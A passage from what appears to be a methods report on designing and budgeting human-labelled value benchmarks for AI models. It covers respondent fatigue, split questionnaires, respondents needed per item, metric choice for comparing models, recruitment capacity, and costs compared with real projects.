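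A builder can check for fatigue at no extra cost by randomising the order of items and recording each item's position. In the running example, about 25 of an item's 50 labels come from the first half of a session and 25 from the second. That is too few to compare the halves for a single item, but the whole benchmark has 25,000 labels from each half. Clear-cut items are especially useful here, because if nearly everyone gives the obvious answer early in the session and noticeably fewer do late, people have stopped reading carefully.

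### Do people settle on a rule?

With reflective labels, another problem can affect even respondents who aren't tired. After many similar dilemmas, someone may settle on a rule, such as always saving the larger number of people, and apply it without considering each case.

The rule may be the product of careful thought, but a researcher learns little more from 29 answers that follow it than from the rule itself. The respondent may also overlook a detail in a later scenario that she would have found important if she had seen that scenario first. A benchmark builder who pays for reflection on every item would then get it on perhaps the first five.

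There is little direct evidence on whether people stop weighing each item as they answer more of them. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the people who came to rely on fewer features may have found a rule or been tired. The candidate choices provide some evidence against such a shift. If many people had started to choose by party alone, the effect of party would have grown and the effect of education would have shrunk, but both changed very little between the second choice and the thirtieth. These stable averages don't prove that people were still weighing each candidate, because they could hide a change if some people settled on party and others on education.

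A small experiment could test this with moral scenarios. Each of 400 people would read 15 dilemmas about keeping promises, plus one in which keeping the promise would let a child drown. Half would read the drowning case first and half would read it last. If people settle on a rule, more of those who read it last will say the promise should be kept. At the running example's rates, the experiment would cost about $1,300, and it would usually detect a difference of 15 percentage points.

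Mixing topics within a session should make it harder for respondents to answer by applying a rule, but the cheapest approach is to give one briefing for the whole session, so respondents see 26 similar cases in a row. A new briefing for every five items would limit this to five in a row. That adds 7 cents per label, which may be worth paying for that reason alone.

### How can a builder divide the items among people?

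One person would need almost ten hours to answer all 1,000 items, so each respondent has to get only part of the benchmark. Survey researchers call this a split questionnaire design. In *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter* (2025), the German social science institute GESIS explains that the researcher divides the questions into modules and randomly assigns some of the modules to each respondent.

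Take a tiny benchmark of twelve items, A to L. Each person can answer four of them, and each item needs 50 answers. If every answer is usable, the builder needs 150 people and can divide the items among them in several ways:

| Method | Sets of items | People per set |
|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks | ABCD, EFGH, IJKL | 50 |
| Overlapping blocks | ABCD, CDEF, EFGH, GHIJ, IJKL, KLAB | 25 |
| Individual random sets | A new draw of four items for each person | 1 |

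All three methods cost the same. Separate blocks are the easiest to program. All 50 people who answer A also answer B, C and D, so the researcher can see how answers to those items are related. But if the 50 people in the first block are unusually strict, all four of its items will look less acceptable than they should. The researcher can't easily detect this, because nobody in that block answers any other item.

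Overlapping blocks help separate differences between items from differences between the groups answering them. People who receive items ABCD and people who receive CDEF both answer C and D, so a large difference on those two items suggests that the groups themselves differ. Giving each person an individual random set goes further, because it spreads each strict or lenient person's influence over a different combination of items. The software has to balance the assignments so that every item gets 50 answers, rather than 35 for some and 65 for others.

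The choice matters more in a full benchmark, where a thousand items make 35 blocks of 28 or 29. Items in the same block share all 50 respondents, while items in different blocks share none. With individual random sets, any two items share only one or two respondents on average. That is enough for comparing a model's answers with people's answers item by item, but too few to show whether people who approve of one action also approve of another. A builder who wants to study such patterns can give everyone the same two items in addition to their own sets. This adds less than 2 cents per label, as two control questions would.

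The order of items within each set should also vary. The simplest method is rotation, where some people see ABCD and others see BCDA, CDAB or DABC, so each item appears equally often in each position. This spreads any fatigue evenly across the items, but B still comes straight after A in three of the four orders. If reading A changes how people see B, rotation will leave most of that effect in place. Fully random order breaks up such pairs and is almost as easy to program.

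Peytchev and Peytcheva tested whether splitting a questionnaire could reduce the errors caused by its length. They took answers given early in the survey, deleted a random third, and filled the gaps with statistical predictions. The resulting averages differed from those of the complete early answers by 0.06 points, compared with 0.39 for answers given late. But nobody took a shorter survey, so the test shows that the predictions added little error and leaves open whether splitting makes people more attentive. A value benchmark should avoid predicted answers anyway, because it needs K real answers per item and doesn't need a complete set from each person.

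Short forms may attract only a few more people. Sarraf and Jony (2026), in *Improving College Student Survey Response Rates*, invited about 63,000 American students who had ignored an earlier survey. They offered each student either the full 109 questions or one of five short forms with 14 to 20 questions. Among first-year students, the average response rate per college was 3.8% for the short forms and 3.3% for the full one; among final-year students, it was 4.6% and 3.0%. The full form still produced more answers in total, because each respondent was asked at least five times as many questions. On a paid crowd platform, invitations cost nothing, so a low response rate matters mainly because it affects who takes part.

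### Does a second request solve the problem?

A researcher can ask the same people to return for the remaining items instead of giving different items to different people, but this has worked poorly. In *Modular survey design*, Peytchev, Peytcheva and colleagues (2020) asked people at the end of one part of a survey to complete another. According to Hanson and colleagues, the parts were 15-minute halves of a 30-minute questionnaire. The two-part request increased nonresponse and did not reduce skipped questions or measurement error. Paying a larger share of the reward for the first part seemed to raise participation.

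Andreadis and Kartsounidou left a longer break. They surveyed candidates for the Greek parliament in 2015 with a questionnaire that took about 50 minutes. One group received all of it at once. The other received nine questions and then, at least 15 days after answering them, the remaining 76. In the second group, 40.8% completed the first part, compared with 34.5% who completed the undivided questionnaire in the first group. But only half of those who received the second part finished it, so 20.5% of the group completed both. The second part also went out while Greece was close to leaving the euro, which may have distracted the politicians.

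Those who did return wrote more, averaging 125 characters on a question about the country's main problems, compared with 84 in the undivided survey. They also chose the neutral midpoint somewhat less often in one section, but they were no better on speeding, straight-lining or skipping. The break may have refreshed them, but the least willing people may also have dropped out, since anyone who came back for another 76 questions was probably keen to begin with.

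Tezina, Lebedev and Mavletova describe a 2018 experiment by Toepoel and Lugtig that found a similar trade-off. Dividing a survey into more parts left fewer questions unanswered but made more people drop out.

The loss would probably be smaller on Prolific, where about 90% of people returned for the second wave of the sacrificial-dilemma study. A second session makes sense if respondents are hard to find or have already spent hours in training. Otherwise there is no need to bring the same people back, since another 20 minutes costs $5.33 whether the respondent is returning or new, and a new respondent doesn't have to be persuaded to return.

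## How many respondents does each item need?

The running example gives each item 50 respondents. That is far more than needed to find the majority answer when opinion is lopsided, but too few to estimate the split precisely when opinion is evenly divided. To tell which of two models is closer to people, the number needed can range from one to over a hundred, depending on how the researcher scores the models.

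### How many people does it take to find the majority answer?

In Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, there is a simple formula for the chance that a majority vote comes out wrong. Suppose n people answer (n is odd) and each has a probability φ of giving the minority answer. The number of minority answers, X, then follows a binomial distribution, and the vote is wrong if these answers outnumber the rest:

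chance of a wrong majority = P(X ≥ (n + 1)/2)

Liao and colleagues worked with image labels, where a minority answer is a mistake. On a value item it is just a different opinion, but the formula still gives the chance that a sample's majority differs from the population's. These are the smallest panels that find the right majority at least 95% of the time:

| True split | Respondents needed | Price of plain labels |
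|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 3 | $0.65 |
| 80–20 | 7 | $1.51 |
| 70–30 | 17 | $3.66 |
| 60–40 | 67 | $14.41 |
| 55–45 | About 270 | About $58 |

If the population splits 60–40 on an item, a sample of 50 respondents will show the wrong majority about 6% of the time and a tie about 4% of the time. Adding respondents can't identify a majority on an evenly split item, because there isn't one.

A builder doesn't know the split in advance, but can estimate it roughly from ten plain labels, which cost $2.15. If at least eight of the ten agree, the item is probably lopsided. Items with a 90–10 split reach that level of agreement 93% of the time, and evenly split items reach it 11% of the time. The builder can then buy more answers for items where fewer than eight agree.

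Liao and colleagues cut labeling costs by predicting which scheduled workers will disagree with the majority and canceling their tasks. This removes 35% of the work and preserves more than 99.9% of the majority labels. A value benchmark should not copy this method, because on moral questions it would exclude dissenting answers.

### How many does it take to estimate the share who hold each view?

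Most value benchmarks need the split itself, not just the majority. If a share p of the population gives an answer and K people respond, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/K)

| Respondents (K) | Margin at an even split | Margin at 90–10 | Price of plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 12 points | $5.38 |
| 50 | 14 points | 8 points | $10.75 |
| 100 | 10 points | 6 points | $21.50 |
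| 400 | 5 points | 3 points | $86.00 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. With 50 respondents, a 30-point gap between people and a model stands out clearly on a single item, but a 10-point gap could easily be chance. About one estimate in twenty will be off by more than the 14-point margin, so a benchmark of 1,000 evenly split items will contain about 50 items with errors that large. A list of the items on which a model differs most from people will include many of these items.

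The margins are wider for subgroups. If half of the 50 respondents are women, each sex has 25 answers and a margin of 20 points, and the difference between the sexes has a margin of 28 points. Only about six respondents would come from a group that makes up 12% of the population, too few to say much about any item. To report five groups separately, each to within 10 points, a builder needs 500 respondents per item, which costs $107.50 for plain labels. Recruiting each group directly is much cheaper than sampling the whole population, which would take over 800 respondents to reach 100 people from the 12% group.

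Subgroup estimates need fewer respondents per item when they are averaged over many items. If 25 women answer each of 40 items on one topic, that gives 1,000 answers from women, and if each answer comes from a different woman, the average has a margin of error of about 3 points. So a benchmark with 50 respondents per item can show that women and men differ on a topic, but it can rarely show which items they differ on.

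### How many does it take to compare two models?

Random errors on single items partly cancel out over a whole benchmark, so it might seem that a few answers per item would be enough to rank two models. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that this is often untrue. No dataset has enough answers to try every combination of N and K, so they simulated the answers:

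1. They took an existing dataset with several ratings per item and fitted one distribution to the items' average ratings and another to the spread of ratings within items.
2. They drew N artificial items from these distributions, and K human ratings for each.
3. They drew K ratings per item for model A in exactly the same way, so that A matched people perfectly. For model B, they first shifted each item's average by a random amount, up to a limit they had set.
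4. They scored both models against the human ratings and recorded the difference.
5. They repeated this thousands of times, and again with the ratings of A and B mixed together. The p-value is the share of mixed runs that produce a difference at least as large as the real comparison does.

Model A is better by design, so a large enough benchmark should give a p-value below 0.05. Five to ten responses per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, telling the models apart by mean absolute error (the average distance between people's mean rating and the model's) took at least 25 respondents per item. For a fixed number of labels, using fewer items with more respondents each, up to 100, usually helped.

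With the limit on B's shifts at 0.1, comments rated for toxicity needed 2,000 labels in total, 100 on each of 20 comments, while tweets about Brexit needed 100,000. Smaller differences between models take many more labels to detect. The toxicity comments needed 10,000 labels with the limit at 0.05, but 500 with the limit at 0.2. A set of comments rated for hate speech was an exception to the pattern of many respondents per item. It needed 4,000 labels at ten per comment when the limit was 0.1, and 200 at one per comment when the limit was 0.2.

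Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran a similar simulation for answers that fall into categories, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", which is closer to most value benchmarks. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 labels and K from 1 to 500. Model B's answers came from a mixture of people's own split (70%) and a random one (30%). Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches people's. Total variation compares the full splits, and on a two-option item it is twice the gap that Russo and colleagues measured. The smallest adequate totals were:

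| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 labels, K = 1 | 1,000 labels, K = 120 |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 labels, K = 1 | 500 labels, K = 80 |
| D3CODE (offensiveness) | 2,500 labels, K = 2 | 1,000 labels, K = 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 labels, K = 1 | 250 labels, K = 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, change of job | 500 labels, K = 100 | 250 labels, K = 240 |

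For every dataset, at least one measure could separate the models with 1,000 labels or fewer, almost always with more than ten respondents per item. Based on this, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend using more items to check models against the majority and more respondents per item to capture the range of opinion. They think the usual one to five respondents are often too few.

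The figure of 1,000 labels has limited use because it covers only eight items at K = 120. In the simulation, any eight items will show that model B is worse, because it is worse in the same general way on every item. A real model may match people on privacy but differ from them on family duties, and eight items could easily miss one of these subjects.

The best K also depends on which statistic the researcher wants. With 1,000 toxicity labels, Pandita and colleagues got the lowest p-value for total variation at K = 120, but the narrowest confidence interval at K = 5. They couldn't afford to test their advice on newly collected answers, and *Thesis Proposal* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) still lists this as future work.

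In all these simulations, K is both the number of people and the number of replies from each model, so some of the benefit of a high K must come from measuring more precisely how each model's answers split. Extra model replies cost very little, and a researcher can ask a model the same question 1,000 times and still pay only 50 people. The simulations don't separate the two effects, so they probably overstate how many people a benchmark needs.

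Much less data is enough for a cruder question, such as whether a language model can replace human annotators as a judge. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a method for deciding this. Across 20 datasets, models that passed with 300 items usually passed with about 100, and three annotations per item were sufficient. But the score used to decide whether a model passed needed more items to stabilize where people disagreed, and most value benchmarks are about such disagreement.

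### Why does the choice of measure matter so much?

Small samples distort different measures in different ways. Suppose people split evenly on an item, half of model A's replies call the behaviour acceptable, and 60% of model B's do. The researcher has sampled both models often enough to know these shares exactly. A's true gap is zero and B's is 10 points, but the researcher compares both with the answers of only K people. On average, the measured gaps are:

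| Respondents (K) | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.8 points | 18.8 points | 0 |
| 10 | 12.3 points | 14.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 25 | 8.1 points | 11.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 5.6 points | 10.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 10.1 points | 6.1 points |

With five respondents, the perfect model and the flawed one get the same average score. Five people can't split evenly, so the perfect model always misses, and the flawed model's errors happen to add up to the same total. Adding thousands more such items would not separate them. This is an extreme case, but on any disputed item, having few respondents hides part of the difference between models.

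Accuracy, by contrast, reflects more of the difference between models when K is small. With many respondents per item, it reduces everyone's answers to the majority verdict. If 70% of people call something acceptable, a model that calls it acceptable 60% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time both get full marks. Adding respondents then helps very little. With K = 1, the "majority" is one person's answer, and how often it matches a single reply from a model depends on how people's answers and the model's are split.

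Pandita and colleagues show the effect with 2,500 simulated toxicity labels, split so that each item gets K respondents. Judged by accuracy, the better model came out ahead in 86% of runs at K = 1, 65% at K = 10 and 41% at K = 100. They explain that accuracy rises for both models as K grows, which lets the worse one catch up. Ties probably also contributed, since K = 100 leaves only 25 items. Judged by total variation, the better model came out ahead least often at moderate K, in about 77% of runs at K = 5 to 25, compared with 86% at K = 1 and 87% at K = 250.

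A value benchmark may still need more than one answer per item. On the item where 70% of people answer "acceptable", a model that reproduces this split matches a randomly chosen person 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always answers "acceptable" matches 70% of the time, so it scores better even though it shows none of the disagreement. Russo and colleagues found that real models often repeat one verdict. The simulations never test this case because they add random errors to the worse model.

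A third measure, called wins, counts the items on which one model is closer to people than the other. Homan and colleagues expect extra respondents to help less than extra items here, because small changes in the scores often leave the winner of an item unchanged. Their results support this only when the models differ a lot. For smaller differences, 100 respondents per item was usually the best split for wins too.

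A researcher can avoid much of the problem by squaring the gap on each item before averaging. Random error in people's answers then adds the same amount, p(1 − p)/K, to every model's average score. In the example with five respondents, A's average squared gap is 0.05 and B's is 0.06. Both scores are still too high, but given enough items, A correctly ranks ahead of B. This works only if the researcher samples each model many times, because too few replies would add random error of a different size to each model's score. Neither of the studies led by Pandita includes this measure.

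### What if the same people answer many items?

All the margins above assume independent answers. This is reasonable for a single item, because 50 different people answer it. But someone who is strict about lying will probably be strict on every item about lying, so a researcher learns less from her 29 answers than from 29 answers by different people.

Survey statisticians account for the loss by dividing the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items each person answers and r is the correlation between one person's answers to different items. If r is 0.05 (an illustrative value), the running example's 50,000 labels give an estimate of how often people call behaviour acceptable over the whole benchmark that is about as precise as one from 21,000 independent labels. If the same 50 people answered all 1,000 items, the labels would be equivalent to only about 1,000 independent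 ones. A comparison of two models loses less precision, because both are compared with the same people's answers and some of the error cancels out.

In their 2026 paper on multi-level annotator modeling, Pandita and colleagues tested how much this matters for comparing models. They repeatedly drew items and raters from real datasets rather than generating answers from a fitted distribution. Model A's answers came from another random draw of human raters, and model B's came from the same kind of draw with some answers replaced at random. DICES suits this method well because all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could use the same set of raters for every conversation.

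With 30% of model B's answers replaced, comparing the models by accuracy took 5,000 labels, 40 on each of 125 conversations. Comparing them by mean absolute error, here the distance between the full splits, took 1,000, with 100 on each of ten conversations. When the researchers ignored which rater gave each answer and drew new raters for each conversation, both totals stayed the same but the p-values were lower, and 40 raters per conversation were enough for mean absolute error.

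The effect was larger for models that differed less. With 20% of the answers replaced, separating the models by mean absolute error took 2,500 labels with the same raters throughout and 1,000 with new raters for each conversation. Accuracy took 25,000 labels with new raters, and with the same raters it could not separate the models even with 50,000.

The toxicity comments came in batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch. Accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error. Across all eight measures, the number rose by a factor of two to five. Surveys that divide their items into separate blocks create the same kind of batch, which is another reason to give each respondent an individual random set of items.

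One rater per comment was still the best choice for accuracy on the toxicity data, with or without batches. This may partly be an artefact, because each comment had only five real ratings and a simulated panel of 20 reused those five. Pandita and colleagues found that the DICES results began to resemble the toxicity results when they cut DICES down to five raters, and suggest the small number of raters may be the reason.

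The advice to buy more items rather than more respondents for accuracy is also less secure than it looked. *Forest vs Tree* found that the best K for accuracy on DICES was 1, with a total of 1,000 labels, while the later paper found it was 40, with 5,000. Keeping the same raters can't explain the change, since drawing new raters for each conversation also gave 40. The two simulations generate people's answers and the worse model's errors differently, and the best split between items and respondents evidently depends on such details.

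### Should a benchmark of reflective labels have fewer items?

A builder who can afford 10,000 reflective labels could cover 1,000 items with 10 respondents each, or 200 items with 50 each. With 50 respondents per item, the benchmark measures an evenly split item to within 14 percentage points, compared with 31 when there are 10. The average gap also shows about twice as much of the difference between the two models in the table above.

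A benchmark with fewer items covers fewer situations, but it loses less precision than one might expect. If a model's true gap varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 200 randomly chosen items has a margin of error of about 2 points, compared with 1 point for 1,000 items. With ten items the margin is 9 points, so the tiny benchmarks that did well in the simulations are a poor example to follow. A few hundred items seem a sensible compromise unless the builder wants to report results for many topics separately.

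Briefings strengthen the case for fewer items, because each separate briefing costs about $120 to prepare, however few people read it. Using thousands of items with few respondents each makes more sense for plain labels, and only if the builder wants an overall ranking of models, uses the squared gap, and does not plan to draw conclusions about particular items.

A reflective procedure can also change how many respondents an item needs. If it makes people disagree more, as the preparatory conversation did in the study by Munir and colleagues, K has to rise. For example, if people split 90–10 on an item when they answer at once and 70–30 after reading a briefing, estimating the share to within 10 points takes 35 plain labels but 81 briefed ones. A briefing that serves five items raises the price of a label by less than half, to 31 cents, but the cost of the item more than triples, from $7.50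 to about $25.

For answers on a rating scale, the number of respondents needed for a given margin of error rises with the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation goes from 1.0 to 1.2 scale points, an item needs 44% more respondents. Items that already split evenly between two options need no extra respondents, because people can't disagree more than that. If reflection brings people's answers closer together, an item needs fewer respondents. Before fixing K for the whole benchmark, the builder could check which of these happens by running a pilot that gives the same 20 or 30 items to two groups, one with the reflection procedure and one without.

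## What would a 1,000-item benchmark cost under each design?

In the running example, 50 plain labels for each of 1,000 items cost about $10,750. Requiring a paragraph of reasons with every label raises the cost to $78,000. Adding a briefing for every item and a second round a week later brings it to about $252,000. These sums cover respondents' pay and the platform's fee.

| Design | Items per session | Sessions | People | Cost |
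|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 29 | 2,020 | 2,020 | $10,750 |
| One briefing for every five items | 20 | 2,920 | 2,920 | $15,600 |
| One sentence of reasons | 12 | 4,870 | 4,870 | $26,000 |
| Plain labels with a retest | 29 | 4,890 | 2,760 | $26,100 |
| One briefing for every item | 9 | 6,500 | 6,500 | $34,650 |
| A paragraph of reasons | 4 | 14,620 | 14,620 | $78,000 |
| Briefing for every item, paragraph and retest | 3 | 47,280 | 26,680 | $252,000 |

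The number of people is based on each person taking at most one session per wave. In the two designs with a retest, the cost covers 50,000 matched pairs, or 100,000 usable answers.

The cost of the paragraph design, for example, works out as follows:

1. An item takes 225 seconds, so four fit into the 17 minutes left after the fixed time.
2. With a usable share of 0.855, a session yields 4 × 0.855 = 3.42 usable labels.
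3. The benchmark needs 50,000 / 3.42 = 14,620 sessions.
4. Twenty minutes at $16 an hour cost $5.33, so the sessions cost about $78,000.

Four items take only 18 minutes, including the fixed time, so this budget pays for two idle minutes per session. Paying for 18 minutes would lower the total to $70,000. Lengthening the session to just under 22 minutes would fit a fifth item and lower the total to $68,000.

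### Why does the combined design cost so much?

A briefing and a paragraph each add time to the session, so using both adds roughly the sum of their separate costs. An item with both takes about five minutes, and 50,000 such labels from a single wave cost $104,000.

A retest repeats the whole procedure, so it multiplies the cost of any label by about 2.4 once losses are counted. That adds $15,000 for plain labels, but $148,000 for labels with a briefing and a paragraph. A builder who estimated the extra cost of the briefing, the paragraph and the retest separately, then added all three to the cost of plain labels, would budget $117,000, less than half the cost of the combined design.

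If another 10% of the labels in each wave have to be discarded for poor justifications, independently across waves, only 81% of the pairs remain usable and the total cost rises to $311,000.

The cost of the combined design falls to $174,000 if five items share a briefing and the session runs to 23 minutes. It falls further, to $122,000, if respondents also write reasons only in the first wave and just reread the briefing and answer again in the second.

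### Are there enough people, and how long would they take?

Prolific's *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down* advertises more than 200,000 active participants, meaning people who have taken part in a study within the previous three months. CloudResearch says Connect has "tens of thousands" of participants, all in the United States, so the combined design might need most of Connect's pool.

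CloudResearch also publishes typical speeds. A study of 1,000 to 2,000 people usually fills within half a day, and one of more than 5,000 within two to three days. The larger studies therefore gain roughly 1,700 to 2,500 people a day. If that pace held for even bigger samples, and if second-wave invitations went out a week after each person's first session, the designs would take about this long:

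| Design | Share of Prolific's active pool | Collection time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 1% | About a day |
| Plain labels with a retest | 1.4% | 9 to 10 days |
| One briefing for every item | 3% | 3 to 4 days |
| A paragraph of reasons | 7% | 6 to 9 days |
| Briefing for every item, paragraph and retest | 13% | 3 to 4 weeks |

The longer estimates are probably optimistic. The speeds come from a company selling the service, which doesn't specify the session length. The keenest people sign up first, so recruitment should slow as a study uses up the pool. Prolific's *How long does it take to recruit participants for my study?* guarantees no timeframe and advises researchers to check how many eligible people were active in the past week, since the three-month count includes many who rarely log in.

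Samples of this size are also unusual. *What over 1,000,000 participants tell us about online research protocols* (2023) draws on the records of Prolific and Gorilla, a company that hosts online experiments. Of 152,127 Prolific studies in 2022, half recruited 50 people or fewer, and 9,345 recruited at least 500. About 30,000 to 40,000 fewer people were active at weekends than in midweek, which is a reason to start a large study on a Monday. Among Gorilla studies that recruited through a platform, 76% of participants finished, and the rest dropped out or failed a check. At that rate, as many as 19,000 people might have to start the paragraph design to produce 14,620 finished sessions.

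The second wave should add little beyond the wait. In *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific*, 254 of 331 people answered a survey about vaccination again after roughly a year, most within 24 hours of its launch. Of the 77 who didn't, 69 were no longer active on the platform. Over a shorter period, Prolific cites a study that kept 82% of 2,500 people through four weekly waves, which means about 94% came back each time. The company presumably chose a success to advertise, but the figure suggests that the running example's 90% return rate is attainable with thousands of people.

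The builder of a benchmark aimed at adults in general would therefore run out of money before running out of participants. In a small population, participants would run out first. If only 1,000 active participants speak the language a builder needs, each would have to complete two sessions for plain labels, 15 for paragraphs, and 47 for the combined design.

### What happens if people take several sessions?

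Reusing respondents saves only a modest amount of money because it barely changes the number of sessions. The saving comes from reducing the fixed time, since people who already know the task don't need the full instructions. If fixed time falls from three minutes to one after the first session, later sessions have room for five paragraphs instead of four. Suppose the builder offers everyone ten sessions and 89% return each time, as in the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies. The average person then completes about six sessions. The paragraph design needs about 1,900 people instead of 14,620, and its cost falls from $78,000 to $64,000.

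Dropouts matter much less here than in a retest. Someone who leaves after three sessions has still supplied three sessions of usable labels, and another person can answer the remaining items. Even retention as poor as Keswani and colleagues had would mainly mean recruiting more people.

Averages over the whole benchmark are less precise when people take six sessions, because a strict person then affects about 30 items instead of four. At the earlier illustrative correlation of 0.05, the 50,000 labels give about as much precision as 43,000 independent ones when everyone takes one session, and about as much as 20,000 when people take six. People who judge 30 cases also have more opportunity to settle on a rule.

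At the extreme, the same 50 or 60 people could answer every item. With paragraphs, each would need 250 sessions, or 83 hours. That is a part-time job about half as long as the ten-week contracts Schmer-Galunder and colleagues gave their annotators.

### Which assumption changes the total most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Plain labels | Plain labels with a retest | A paragraph of reasons | All three combined |
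|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,750 | $26,100 | $78,000 | $252,000 |
| 25 respondents per item | $5,400 | $13,000 | $39,000 | $126,000 |
| 100 respondents per item | $21,500 | $52,200 | $156,000 | $504,000 |
| 400 respondents per item | $86,000 | $209,000 | $624,000 | $2.0 million |
| 100 items | $1,100 | $2,600 | $7,800 | $25,200 |
| 10,000 items | $107,500 | $261,000 | $780,000 | $2.5 million |
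| Company fee on Prolific | $11,500 | $27,900 | $83,500 | $270,000 |
| Pay of $20 an hour | $17,900 | $43,500 | $130,000 | $420,000 |
| Half return for the second wave | No change | $38,000 | No change | $367,000 |

The number of items affects the total most, but only because it can vary so much. Doubling the items, the respondents per item or the hourly pay doubles the bill. But builders might reasonably choose anything from 100 to 10,000 items, while few would pay five times as much per hour. Paragraphs cost seven times as much as plain labels, a bigger difference than pay, fees and retention make combined.

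A 10,000-item benchmark could also need more people than the pool contains. If each person takes part once, the paragraph design needs 146,000 people, almost three quarters of Prolific's active participants. The combined design needs 267,000, more than Prolific has, so its builder would have to reuse respondents.

Fees and taxes hardly matter by comparison. Prolific charges value-added tax only on its own fee, and only to some customers. At a rate of 20%, the tax adds 5% to a university's bill. According to CloudResearch, universities new to Connect pay no fee for their first ten days, and that is long enough to collect every plain label for about $8,100.

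Underestimating labeling time by as much as for the *MoCa* stories would raise the total cost of plain labels to $20,000, which is a good reason to run a pilot first.

The cost also depends on where participants live. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values in four Asian countries, reports that an hour of a participant's time through local annotation companies, including the companies' fees, cost about $15 in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in both Japan and Singapore. At these rates instead of the example's $16, 50 plain labels per item from each country would cost $61,000 in total, assuming people read equally fast in every language.

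### What have real projects paid?

Small surveys show how much the pay rate alone can change the cost of a quick answer. For *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.45 for an estimated ten minutes of work, answering 20 two-option questions about products. At that rate, 50,000 answers would cost about $5,100, including the platform's 40% fee, before any exclusions.

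*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reports a better-paid survey, in which graduates recruited through Prolific received $4 for answering ten questions, some about morality or religion. The survey took under ten minutes, so they earned at least $24 an hour. Six of the 86 respondents failed the attention check. Each remaining answer cost 43 cents, or 57 cents with a fee of one third. Including the fee, 50,000 answers would cost about $29,000.

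Large preference datasets for training language models are closer in size to the running example. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Ganguli and colleagues that crowdworkers for a dataset of roughly 39,000 samples cost at least $60,000. That is at least $1.54 per sample, or $1.33 based on the 45,000 samples in the public release. At these prices, 50,000 samples would cost $67,000 to $77,000, about the same as the paragraph design, although the workers had a different task.

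A small trained team can be cheaper but takes far longer. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 annotators compared pairs of model replies to train a model that scores such replies. Each comparison took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents. The team completed 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week over about nine months. At those rates, 50,000 labels would cost $5,000 to $35,000 and take four to six months. A team of that size also couldn't supply answers from 50 different people for any item.

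The running example may underestimate the cost of collecting reasons when the material is difficult. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that annotators giving numerical preferences between pieces of computer code got through about 90 pairs an hour and were paid €14 an hour. For annotation with rationales, the researchers estimated six pairs an hour and paid about €15 an hour. A pair therefore cost 16 cents without rationales and €2.50 with them, about 16 times as much, compared with seven times in the running example. If people justified moral answers at six an hour, the 50,000 labels would cost at least $156,000. Code takes longer to explain than most everyday dilemmas, so the actual cost would probably be lower.

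Researchers at Meta collected answers on a larger scale than any design here when they built Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports 233,319 comparisons, 44% of them with written explanations. Those roughly 103,000 explanations would cost $160,000 at the running example's price for a label with a paragraph. Most of the effort went into covering many prompts, and only about 2,600 sets of replies have ten or more annotators. For the separate representative survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in five countries. Each person answered 20 of 60 prompts, which produced 300,000 answers, or about 5,000 per prompt. This approach measures each country's opinion precisely, but on only 60 prompts.

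### What does an expert-written benchmark cost?

A builder could also pay experts to write criteria for good moral reasoning. *MOREBENCH* (2025) has 1,000 scenarios, the same number as the running example, averaging 195 words each. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging a model's reasoning about them, such as whether the model recognises that a climber's illness could endanger the rest of the team. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, all reviewed by a second expert.

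The only public detail about pay is that it was "well above local minimum wage standards", so any total is a guess. If each scenario took two hours of expert time, including the review, 1,000 scenarios would take 2,000 hours, or about 38 hours per expert.

To test the criteria, two experts each judged whether model responses met them in 7,176 cases, and others wrote 120 arguments of about 500 words. At 20 seconds per judgment and three seconds per word, this adds 130 hours. At €22 an hour, the rate the study of code preferences paid in its expert survey, the whole project would cost about €47,000. At $100 an hour, which may be more realistic for philosophers with doctorates, it would cost $213,000.

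Expert criteria are therefore not clearly cheaper than 50 paragraphs per item from the crowd. Each list of criteria reflects the views of two experts and the research team. It can be used to check whether a model overlooked something important, but not to measure how the public divides over the dilemma.

Running the models costs almost nothing compared with either design. When MoReBench tested language models as graders, the most accurate one cost $156, and the one it adopted cost $1.91 and was almost as accurate.

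### What comes on top of the payments?

Preparing the items at the *MoCa* team's rate would add $7,400. Including that and the work of writing separate briefings, the combined design would cost about $380,000, excluding the cost of reading or sorting the written reasons.

Adding a second language requires translation as well as respondents who speak it. The 1,000 items contain 100,000 words, which would cost $10,000 to translate at an assumed 10 cents a word. Translating separate briefings, which contain 300,000 words, would add $30,000, while shared briefings would add $6,000. The Community Alignment researchers used professional translators for their survey, but only for 60 prompts and the replies to them.

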